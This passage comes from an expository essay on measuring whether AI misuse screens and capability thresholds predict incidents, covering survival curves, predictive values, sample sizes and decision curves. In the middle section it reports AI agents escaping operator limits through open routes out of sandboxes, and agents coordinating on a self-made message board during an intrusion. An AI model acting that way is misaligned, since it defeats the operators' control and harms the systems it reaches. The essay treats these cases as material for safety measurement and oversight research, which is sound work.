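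The provider can act on most flags immediately but wait, say, 30 days before acting on a random sample. This leaves fewer accounts alone, and for less time, than suspending enforcement throughout the study. During the delay, researchers can observe what flagged accounts do without enforcement. They can also measure how many incidents enforcement prevents by comparing the delayed accounts with those acted on immediately, provided they can recognise banned users who return under new names.

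If 8% of flagged accounts have an incident in a year, only about 0.67% have one in a month, so a study would need to delay action on 6,000 accounts to see 40 incidents. The provider with 500 flags could not do this, but 6,000 is about 0.05% of the accounts Anthropic banned in six months. A 30-day delay also doesn't directly measure the hazard in the other eleven months, which may be lower because the most dangerous accounts have their incidents first.

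Chen and colleagues developed a way to learn more from such trials by reweighting the treated group to resemble the people who would, or wouldn't, have had the outcome without treatment. They compute one set of weights from each person's predicted risk without treatment and another from the estimated effect of the treatment, then average the two results. This would probably help more with warnings than with bans, because a banned account's outcomes are little guide to what it would otherwise have done.

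The provider can learn from 40 incidents only by letting them happen, which is ethically difficult. Doing so is reasonable if the provider doesn't know whether enforcement does more good than harm, as with a screen that often flags legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledges in *Cybersecurity checks* that it may sometimes flag legitimate security research. The provider can also delay only the ban and keep lighter restrictions, as the Philadelphia trial kept its control group on ordinary probation. It would then measure the risk under those restrictions. Uncertainty about enforcement doesn't justify a delay for accounts where one incident could kill many people, so the provider should exclude them before the randomisation.

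The third design uses accounts that the provider already leaves alone because they score just below the enforcement threshold. Suppose the provider bans accounts that score 0.80 or more. In the next year, 1% of accounts scoring from 0.60 to 0.70 have an incident, as do 2% of those scoring from 0.70 to 0.80. If risk keeps rising by one percentage point per band, it would be 3% for scores from 0.80 to 0.90 and 4% above that. If it keeps doubling, it would be 4% and 8%. The two estimates are fairly close just above the threshold but differ by a factor of two in the top band, where the most dangerous accounts are.

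This design is the easiest to justify because it withholds no protection the provider would otherwise have given. But if staff following an account just below the threshold see signs of a planned attack, they have to intervene. The study should record the date and reason, because that account no longer shows what happens without enforcement. The provider also cannot raise the threshold just to get more data on high scores, because the accounts it newly spares would be in the same position as those in a silent trial.

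## Which incidents are counted, and against how much use

All the designs for measuring risk without enforcement start from the provider's list of accounts, including those that never had an incident. Researchers outside the company rarely have such a list. The FDA's register of authorised AI devices is an exception, and the recall studies depended on it. For most other AI products, the public record consists of incident databases, which collect reports of harm from news stories, court cases and members of the public.

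To draw a survival curve, a researcher needs a list of every deployment at risk, with the dates its follow-up began and ended and the date of its incident, if it had one. An incident database gives at most the incident date, and only for deployments that had an incident.

### Incidents without the deployments that had none

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from AIAAIC, a repository of AI controversies, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. In 146 incidents, or 11%, the main failure was that people relied too heavily on a system or that its design made it seem misleadingly human. The researchers call figures like this "prevalence", but caution that they mean frequency within the collection, not how often children who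 use AI come to harm. The share could be 11% whether incidents were common or rare among those children.

The collection also favours sudden, newsworthy harms over those that build up in private, so it probably understates dependence on chatbots. And it isn't always obvious who was at risk. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. A study that follows apps could record an incident for that app, but a study that follows children who use AI could not record it, because the girls in the images had never used the app.

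Dates are another weakness. The OECD monitor gives a full date, but the other two sources give only a year. If a product launched in June 2024 and its incident is dated only "2024", the incident could have happened on launch day or six months later.

An incident database can still help if a provider supplies the flags. Suppose a database lists 100 incidents, each at a different customer of one provider. The provider had flagged 30 of those customers beforehand, and 5% of its customers overall. The sensitivity is 30%, and the risk ratio is (0.30/0.70) × (0.95/0.05), or 8.1, however many customers the provider has. But the gap between the curves depends on that number. With 10,000 customers, 6% of the flagged ones had an incident, and the curves end about 5 points apart. With 10 million, 0.006% did, and nobody could tell the curves apart on a plot. The ratio is right only if incidents at flagged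 and unflagged customers are equally likely to reach the database.

### Could anyone estimate a hazard from the reports?

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, checked this for 22 reported incidents in which AI agents acted, or tried to act, outside the limits their operators had set. Bouke measures time in attempts instead of months. On each attempt, an agent may finish its task properly, stop safely, escape its limits or carry on. An escape requires the agent to try something out of bounds and the environment to let it succeed, so

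hazard of escape = P(agent tries) × P(the try succeeds)

The 22 reports don't give enough information to estimate either factor. A report written after an escape describes the attempt that worked, but not how many attempts came before it or how many the system blocked. In 19 of the 22 cases, an environment that should have been isolated had an open route to the outside. If such incidents became rarer next year, it could be because agents behaved better or because developers had closed those routes.

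The nearest thing to a hazard ratio comes from OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents had improvised a message board during an evaluation with 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A never-solved task was therefore (0.93/198) / (0.07/700), or 47, times as likely to be discussed as one of the others. Bouke points out that this isn't a hazard ratio, because OpenAI didn't publish the number of attempts. An agent has no reason to continue once it solves a task, but may keep trying one it can't solve. If agents made 20 times as many attempts at the never-solved tasks, the ratio per attempt would be only about 2.3.

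Late discovery also affects the counts. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected this on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September. A study whose records closed on 31 July would have missed this incident. Most reports of incidents during evaluations leave out the detection date.

Researchers who run their own evaluations could record every attempt, but few publish the results in a usable form. Bouke audited 102 agent evaluations, of which 26 released at least part of their step-by-step records. The hazard of escape could be estimated from 11 of those 26, in some cases only after relabelling the data. Results from 79 of the 102 didn't separate runs that hit their limit from runs that failed, so readers can't tell which runs were censored.

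Even with complete records, researchers would have to agree on what to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. It also asks whether a failure that recurs, or that spreads across many deployments of one model, is one incident or many. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion. A study of models would record one incident, while a study of individual agents might record 700 but couldn't treat them as independent, because the agents had been exchanging messages.

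Providers' own records have gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### Calendar time and usage time

Bouke counts attempts because an agent that makes more of them has more chances to escape. Usage also varies across customers and products, and a heavily used deployment has more chances of an incident each month than a lightly used one, even if every session is equally safe.

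Suppose every session with a provider's models carries the same risk, one incident per million sessions. Flagged customers run 20,000 sessions a month each, and unflagged ones run 2,000. The chance that a customer is still free of incidents after n million sessions is e⁻ⁿ, which gives these curves:

| Months | Flagged curve | Unflagged curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.2% | 99.4% |
| 6 | 88.7% | 98.8% |
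| 12 | 78.7% | 97.6% |

The hazard ratio is 10 throughout. With a few thousand customers in each group, the log-rank p-value would be minuscule. But if the horizontal axis shows sessions instead of months, the difference disappears:

| Sessions per customer | Flagged reach it after | Unflagged reach it after | Flagged curve | Unflagged curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 9 days | 3 months | 99.4% | 99.4% |
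| 12,000 | 18 days | 6 months | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| 24,000 | 36 days | 12 months | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| 240,000 | 12 months | Not within the year | 78.7% | – |

Flagged deployments are likely to be busier, for at least two reasons. A more capable model is more likely both to cross a danger threshold and to be popular. A misuse classifier that checks every session will also flag heavy users by accident more often than light users. If it wrongly flags one session in 100,000 at random, in a month it will flag about 18% of customers with 20,000 sessions and 2% of those with 2,000.

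Differences in use can also hide a difference in risk. If a flagged model is five times as risky per session but runs a fifth as many sessions as the unflagged models, its time-to-incident curve will match theirs when plotted in calendar time.

The right time scale depends on the decision. A provider choosing which customers to investigate next month should use calendar time, because busy customers will have more incidents. It should also check whether the screen does better than a simple count of sessions, which in this example would pick out the same customers. Someone who wants to know whether a model is unusually dangerous for the amount of use it gets needs to account for usage, either by measuring each deployment's follow-up in cumulative sessions or by keeping calendar time and adjusting for each month's use.

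One session might be a single question about spelling and another an agent working overnight with access to a company's servers, but usage time treats them as similar. Bouke found 17 units in the 102 evaluations, from a single tool call to a minute of running time, and warns that hazards in different units aren't comparable.

### Miles driven in California

Self-driving cars are among the few AI products with public records of use. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their total miles driven autonomously every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these records with the AI Incident Database, which had 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, mostly from the news.

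From January 2019, the monthly numbers of database incidents and official collisions had a correlation of only 0.12. Allowing for a two-month delay in news reports raised it to 0.20, which still wasn't statistically significant. The database was therefore almost useless for tracking changes in the number of collisions.

Between December 2020 and November 2024, the period with mileage figures, the number of database incidents per month was roughly flat, while the number per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the incident counts are explained by growth in driving rather than an increase in danger. They estimate that the scale of deployment grew about a hundredfold over the whole period of the database. The fall in the rate could be chance (p = 0.27), so the data don't establish that the cars became safer. But incident counts alone can't show whether risk per mile changed.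 If a fleet drives ten times as far and has the same number of incidents, its risk per mile has fallen by 90%.

Nobody records how many people make deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars that programmers had given eight deepfake projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and halved the weight of each star every two years. Stars measure interest in the tools, not how often people use them, so the paper treats the results as a description of reporting rather than of risk.

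Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that federal crash reports on self-driving cars don't adjust for miles driven, can include several entries for one crash, and may be unverified at first. Regulators can use the reports to spot problems, but the company with the most crashes may simply be the one that drives the most.

A better comparison set Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles against a benchmark for human drivers. Lin and colleagues point out that such a comparison also has to match the places, roads and conditions in which the people and the cars drove. They also note that the company with the best usage data has an interest in the result. The same is true of an AI provider that holds both the session logs and the flags.

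### When half the recorded incidents are false

Counting incidents also requires deciding which events qualify, and a language model often does this when there are millions to check. Pinterest uses one to estimate what share of the content its users view breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* how badly a small error rate can distort such an estimate.

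If 1,000 of a million views (0.1%) break a rule, a labeller with 90% recall finds 900 of them. If it also wrongly marks 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless views, it adds 999 false violations. More than half of the recorded violations are then false, and the recorded rate is 0.19% instead of 0.1%.

The recorded rate is recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate). Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

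true rate = (recorded rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Here it is (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%, as it should be.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the false-positive rate. Suppose a team checks the labeller on 5,000 harmless items and finds 5 errors. The observed rate is 0.1%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.23%. Across that range, the corrected rate falls from about 0.17% to below zero. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and, as a rule of thumb, applies the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the recorded rate. Dobi and colleagues also recommend estimating the error rates on a random part of the same sample, because a convenient set of test items may be easier or harder to label than real ones.

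A labeller may also recognise a real incident but put it in the wrong category, which matters if a provider counts only the kind of incident its screen should predict. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into categories of security risk. In human checks, precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions, but 13% for attacks on the databases that models search for relevant text.

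The true number of incidents in a category is the recorded number multiplied by precision and divided by recall. With a precision of 13% and a recall of 50%, 100 recorded incidents would mean 26 real ones. Lambros and Wilson make both adjustments with a statistical model that allows for uncertainty in the two rates. All 323 of their hand checks of precision covered security incidents, so they did not measure precision for the 342 incidents of wider harm, such as discrimination. A labeller's precision is a PPV, so it also falls as real incidents become rarer.

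#### The effect on the hazard ratio

False incidents that fall on flagged and unflagged deployments at the same rate pull the hazard ratio towards 1, as true incidents at harmless deployments do. Consider again the screen with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and 100,000 deployments of which 100 have an incident. A labeller that finds every real incident but wrongly gives one to 0.1% of the other deployments would produce these records:

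| | Deployments | Real incidents | False incidents | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,075 | 80 | 5 | 1.67% |
| Unflagged | 94,925 | 20 | 95 | 0.12% |

The implied hazard ratio drops from 75 to 14, and the apparent sensitivity from 80% to about 43%. The PPV hardly changes, because the flagged group gets only 5 false incidents added to its 80 real ones. The unflagged group gets 95 false incidents, far more than its 20 real ones.

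Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction to each group separately restores the ratio of 75, but only if the false-positive rate is known almost exactly. Estimating the rate at 0.09% gives a ratio of 51, and estimating it at 0.11% gives 142. Having people read all 200 recorded incidents and discard the false ones is far safer, and it doesn't take long when incidents are rare. The reviewers shouldn't know which deployments had a flag, since knowing could influence their decisions. Lambros and Wilson similarly had their reviewer judge each incident from its text before seeing the models' labels.

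The errors aren't always spread evenly between flagged and unflagged accounts. If the screen and the labeller are similar language models, they may make the same mistakes. For example, a vaccine laboratory's questions could lead the screen to flag it wrongly in January and the labeller to record a false incident in March. Shared mistakes raise the hazard ratio, as does watching flagged accounts more closely. A human review of the recorded incidents would help here too.

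### What the law makes companies report

New reporting laws will produce better records of serious incidents, but they are unlikely to supply the missing denominators.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to Prighter's *General-purpose AI models*. The Act's chapter containing Article 55 has applied since August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

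The other duty, in Article 73, covers high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring, and sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. Article 73 isn't one of them, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But under the amended *Article 113*, the rules that classify systems as high-risk because of their use don't apply until 2 December 2027, so the duty probably has little practical effect on those systems until then.

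California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone and, even if nobody is hurt, a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Most of the fraud and spam that a misuse classifier is meant to detect would fall outside both laws.

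Under all these duties, a company has to file a report only after an incident. On the European Commission's reporting template, the company states when the incident began and ended, when it detected the incident, which product was involved and what went wrong. Sidhu and colleagues compare the template with proposals from the OECD and from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. None of the fields they describe covers how many deployments the product has or how much people use it. California already requires self-driving car companies to report a figure of this kind, their yearly mileage.

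## What a study would need to show before a screen is trusted

Even a provider with full records of incidents and usage may have too few incidents to learn much from. The statistical power of a survival comparison depends mainly on the number of incidents, and following more deployments helps only by adding incidents. A provider planning a study should therefore first work out how many incidents it needs.

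### How many incidents are enough

The standard calculation is a formula that Schoenfeld published in 1983. If f is the flagged share and H the true hazard ratio, the number of incidents needed is

D = (z₁ + z₂)² / [f(1 − f)(log H)²]

Here z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true hazard ratio is H.

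For a screen that flags 5% of deployments and has a true hazard ratio of 3, the numerator is 2.80², or 7.85, and the denominator is 0.05 × 0.95 × 1.099², or 0.0573, so the provider needs about 137 incidents. At a base rate of 0.1% a year, it would have to follow about 137,000 deployments for a year to see that many.

Medical studies often need more events than this but far fewer participants. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* plans a heart failure trial with two equal groups and a hazard ratio of about 0.85. The formula gives 1,156 deaths or hospitalisations. About 54% of patients would have one during the trial, so it would need roughly 2,140 patients. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same number of events would take more than a million deployment-years. The protocol for *Sodium channel-inhibiting drugs and cancer survival* compares groups of very unequal size, more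 like those of a risk screen, with 686 patients taking the drugs and 13,003 not taking them. It needs 1,344 deaths to detect a hazard ratio of 1.42.

Schoenfeld's formula is inaccurate for lopsided groups, because it measures the role of chance as if the flag made no difference. In that case 5% of incidents would fall on flagged deployments. With a hazard ratio of 3, the figure is 13.6%, which is the screen's sensitivity. Yang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference with time-to-event outcomes*, derive a formula that allows for the expected effect. When incidents are rare, it amounts to replacing f(1 − f) with sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity). For a hazard ratio of 3 and a power of 80%, the two formulas give:

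| Flagged share | Incidents needed (Schoenfeld) | Incidents needed (allowing for the effect) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 657 | 228 |
| 5% | 137 | 55 |
| 20% | 41 | 27 |
| 50% | 26 | 35 |
| 95% | 137 | 384 |

137 is a cautious target for a screen that flags 5% of deployments, but it is much too low for one that flags 95%, because fewer than 2% of incidents would come from the unflagged group.

Zhong, Hartman and Zhang (2026), in *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes*, start from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence instead of a hazard ratio. When incidents are rare, their formula gives nearly the same answers as the last column. They warn that figures from the data used to develop a test can be too optimistic, and they suggest repeating the calculation over a range of plausible values. The range matters because Schoenfeld's formula requires 137 incidents if the true hazard ratio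 is 3, but 344 if it is 2.

### Detecting a difference and measuring a risk

A study can have plenty of statistical power and still give a poor estimate of the PPV. The screen with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 has a hazard ratio of about 75 at a base rate of 0.1%. For that ratio, Schoenfeld's formula gives a required total of only 9 incidents, and the formula that allows for the effect gives 3. Zhong and colleagues consider such small numbers unsafe and normally set a minimum of 10 expected events.

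With 10 incidents among 10,000 deployments, the screen would be expected to flag about 508 deployments, 8 of which have an incident. The flag would clearly be associated with incidents, but the PPV, estimated at 1.6%, could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 3.1%, and the sensitivity anywhere from 44% to 97%.

How precisely a study can estimate a small PPV depends almost entirely on the number of incidents in the flagged group. The weaker screen, with a hazard ratio of 3, would have about 19 of its 137 incidents among 6,850 flagged deployments. Its PPV would be about 0.27%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.17% to 0.43%. To estimate the PPV to within a fifth of its value, a provider needs about 96 incidents among flagged deployments. For this screen, that means about 700 incidents overall, or 700,000 deployment-years. The more accurate screen needs 120 incidents overall, because four in five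 occur in flagged deployments.

### Screens that flag whole models

Capability thresholds are much harder to study, because there are so few models and a developer may flag all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers Sol, Terra and Luna, three models released in July. OpenAI treated all three as High in both cybersecurity and biology, so the family has no unflagged model for comparison in either area. None reached High in self-improvement, so the family has no flagged model in that area. OpenAI also treated the new versions of Sol and Luna it released in August as High in cybersecurity and biology.

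Of November's GPT-6.2 models, only Astra is High on self-improvement, so a comparison would have just one flagged model and one unflagged one. If the flag were unrelated to risk and exactly one model had an incident, there would still be a 50% chance that it was the flagged one.

A study that compares models with different risk ratings would need to account for differences in their safeguards. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol is rated High in cybersecurity and GPT-6 Astra is rated Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is also significantly harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful help. OpenAI also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools. If GPT-6 Astra had fewer incidents than GPT-5.6 Sol, these safeguards might be the reason, and its Critical rating could still be correct.

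Pooling models from several developers would help only a little. Suppose researchers followed 12 flagged models and 12 unflagged ones for a year. If no unflagged model had an incident, at least 5 of the flagged ones would need to have one for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level by Fisher's exact test.

#### Twelve models without an incident

If none of the 12 flagged models had an incident, a developer might be tempted to conclude that they are safe. But if each had a 22% chance of an incident during the year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the yearly risk is therefore about 22%. In general, the bound for n models without an incident is

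1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A bound of 1% would take 299 models.

Even the 22% upper bound holds only if the models' outcomes are independent. Models in one family often share training methods and safeguards, so one weakness may affect them all. If the 12 models belonged to four families, and every model in a family had the same outcome, there would be only four independent observations, and the upper bound would rise to 53%.

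The bound also covers only incidents that somebody could have detected. If half of all incidents go unnoticed, the bound on the yearly risk with 12 models is about 44%.

#### Many accounts on one model

Each of those models may have thousands of customers, but counting the customers doesn't solve the problem, because their incidents may not be independent. If somebody published a technique that worked on nearly any request, many accounts on the same model could have incidents in the same week. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for such "universal jailbreaks" in the GPT-5.6 models.

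Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of accounts per model and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two accounts on the same model. Dividing the number of accounts by the design effect gives the number of independent accounts that would be equally informative.

Even a tiny correlation between accounts on the same model can make confidence intervals much wider. Suppose half of all models have a yearly incident rate of 0.2% per account, and the other half have almost no incidents. The average rate is then 0.1%, and ρ is about 0.001. With 10,000 accounts on each model, the design effect is 11, so each model's accounts carry as much information as about 900 independent ones, and confidence intervals should be about 3.3 times as wide as those from the usual formula. Each additional account on a model adds less information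 than the one before, and at this correlation a single model can never count for more than 1,000 independent accounts.

More data can still measure one model's rate very precisely. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it answer the final turns of past ChatGPT conversations, and a classifier checked the answers. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. But a precise rate for one model doesn't show whether the threshold will correctly sort the next model.

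A screen that flags accounts is easier to test, because each model will have both flagged and unflagged users. Researchers can compare accounts within each model, so that differences between models don't distort the result. They still have to check for incidents with a shared cause. If 100 of a study's 137 incidents came from one published jailbreak, the result would mostly reflect who copied it. Researchers should report the result with and without those 100 incidents, or count them as one episode.

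### What to report

The provider with 10,000 customers could give readers most of what they need in a short table. These are its figures for the year, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Unit | A customer organisation with one deployment |
| Horizon | One year from the date of the flag |
| Flagged share | 500 of 10,000 (5%) |
| Base rate | 100 of 10,000, or 1.0% (0.8% to 1.2%) |
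| Flagged curve at one year | 92.0%, with 460 still free of incidents |
| Unflagged curve at one year | 99.4%, with 9,440 still free of incidents |
| Risk if flagged (PPV) | 8.0% (5.9% to 10.7%) |
| Risk if unflagged (1 − NPV) | 0.63% (0.49% to 0.81%) |
| Sensitivity at one year | 40% (31% to 50%) |
| Specificity at one year | 95.4% (94.9% to 95.8%) |
| Calibration | 150 incidents predicted among flagged customers, 40 observed |
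| PPV in a population with a base rate of 0.1% | 0.9%, if the error rates carry over |

The calibration row assumes that the provider had forecast a 30% risk for each flagged customer. If the screen gives a score, the provider should compare predicted and observed risks in several score bands, as Royston and Altman did, because a single total can look right even if the forecasts are too high in one band and too low in another.

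A study should print the number of deployments still under follow-up beneath both curves at regular intervals. In the example with ten deployments, the flagged curve ended the year at 30%, but only one flagged deployment was still under follow-up by then, which a reader couldn't tell from the line alone. The confidence intervals should also widen as deployments leave, because an interval based on the original number of flagged deployments would be too narrow.

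The last row of the table is for a provider with a lower base rate. Such a provider should test at least a small sample of its own customers before relying on the 0.9%. A study that used an enriched sample should also report the sampling fractions so that readers can check the weights.

The provider should also state what it did about the flags. Ideally, it ran the screen silently, without acting on them. It should confirm that it fixed the flagging threshold and the definition of an incident before looking at the results. Otherwise it could have tried many thresholds and published the one with the widest gap between the curves.

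### When a low PPV is good enough

With these figures, a provider can estimate how often its flags will be right, but it still has to decide whether to act on them. Even with a PPV as low as 1.6%, acting on the flags could be sensible if a false alarm does little harm and an incident does a great deal.

In 2006, Vickers and Elkin proposed decision curve analysis, a way to weigh true cases caught against false alarms. It starts with the threshold probability, p, which is the risk above which acting on a deployment is worthwhile. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which leaving a cancer untreated is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure. A patient should then have the procedure if the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. More generally, a threshold of p means that catching one true case is worth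 (1 − p)/p false alarms.

The net benefit of acting on a screen's flags is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

where TP is the number of flagged deployments that would have an incident, FP is the number of false alarms and n is the number of all deployments. The second term converts false alarms into the same units as incidents. Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero.

In a population of 100,000 deployments, the screen flags 80 of the 100 that will have an incident and 4,995 that will not. Acting on its flags is better than doing nothing if preventing one incident is worth more than avoiding 4,995/80, or about 62, false alarms. This corresponds to a threshold probability of 1.6%, the same as the screen's positive predictive value (PPV).

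Suppose the provider thinks preventing one incident is worth 99 false alarms, so that p is 1%. The 4,995 false alarms are then as bad as about 50 incidents. Acting on the flags prevents 80 incidents, so the net benefit equals preventing about 30. If preventing one incident were worth only 19 false alarms, the false alarms would be as bad as about 263 incidents, and the provider would do better to ignore the screen.

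A screen also has to do better than acting on every deployment. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which uses screening for opioid misuse as its example, states that a classifier adds value only when its net benefit exceeds those of both treating everybody and treating nobody. Acting on all 100,000 deployments instead of only the flagged ones would prevent 20 more incidents but cause 94,905 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if preventing one incident is worth more than about 4,745 false alarms. The screen is therefore better than acting on every deployment or on none if preventing one incident is worth between 62 and 4,745 false alarms.

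These limits come straight from the ends of the two survival curves. The lower one is the odds against an incident in the flagged group, and the upper one is the odds against an incident in the unflagged group. The upper limit divided by the lower one is 76, the diagnostic odds ratio. If the error rates stay fixed, a lower base rate moves the range but doesn't narrow it:

| Base rate | Acting on flags beats doing nothing above | Acting on everybody is better above |
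|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 625 false alarms per incident | 47,495 |
| 0.1% | 62 | 4,745 |
| 1% | 6.2 | 470 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 43 |

The weaker screen, with a hazard ratio of 3, is the best option for a much narrower range of preferences. At a base rate of 0.1%, a provider would have to consider one incident as bad as about 366 to 1,099 false alarms. The screen's low PPV isn't necessarily a problem, but few providers will have preferences within that range.

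*Decision curve analysis* illustrates why discrimination and calibration alone don't settle such a choice. One of two models for predicting whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer had the better AUROC (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor can't tell from those facts which model would lead to better decisions. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests labelling the axes of the net benefit plot "benefit" and "preference". The preference is the choice of threshold. Data can't supply it, and a provider, its customers and the people an incident would harm may all choose different ones.

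#### What a false alarm costs

How much harm 62 false alarms do depends on how the provider responds to them. If a reviewer spends half an hour on each, preventing one incident takes about 31 hours of work. If each leads to a suspension, 62 innocent customers lose access. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a broader range of requests from users it flags as potentially high-risk, which is a milder option than suspension.

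The calculation also assumes that the action always works. If it prevented only half of the incidents among flagged deployments, the provider would prevent 40 incidents with the same 4,995 false alarms, or one incident for every 125 false alarms. The break-even point is only as precise as the PPV. In the study with 10 incidents, the PPV could be anywhere from 0.7% to 3.1%, so the break-even point could be anywhere from about 31 to 146 false alarms.

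#### Anthropic's biology classifier

Anthropic concluded that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, could significantly help somebody trying to develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Opus 5, answered instead. Anthropic expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

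The alternatives to the broad classifier resemble the two defaults in decision curve analysis, which are to act on nobody or on everybody. Anthropic could have released the model without the classifier, or held it back from every user until the classifier was more precise, which it estimates would have taken weeks or months. The broad classifier mostly affected people with biology questions, and even they still got an answer from a fairly capable model, so a false alarm was much less harmful than a ban.

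In August, Anthropic narrowed the classifier. It rewrote the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model dropped by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now get through much more often.

The 85% drop is in all fallbacks, justified or not. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 fallbacks at launch were for requests that Anthropic wants to block. If the new classifier still caught all 50, 100 of its 150 fallbacks would be false alarms, and precision would have risen from 5% to 33%. If it missed 10 of the 50, the total could still be 150, but precision would be only 27%. Anthropic reports that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but doesn't say how much it misses. Without that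 figure, outsiders can tell that users face fewer fallbacks, but not how much the update reduced protection, if at all.

These error rates also apply to requests, not incidents. A virologist's question about growing a pathogen counts as a correct flag if the rules cover it, even if the goal is only to make a vaccine. Fable 5 still hands over requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists can't yet use it for their research. A fallback harms them much more than it harms a student, and a wrong flag on a vaccine project could delay useful work. Anthropic therefore offers verified life scientists access to some of its models with more permissive safeguards. That makes sense in terms of net benefit if verification works, because malicious users should be rarer in this group and each false alarm does more harm.
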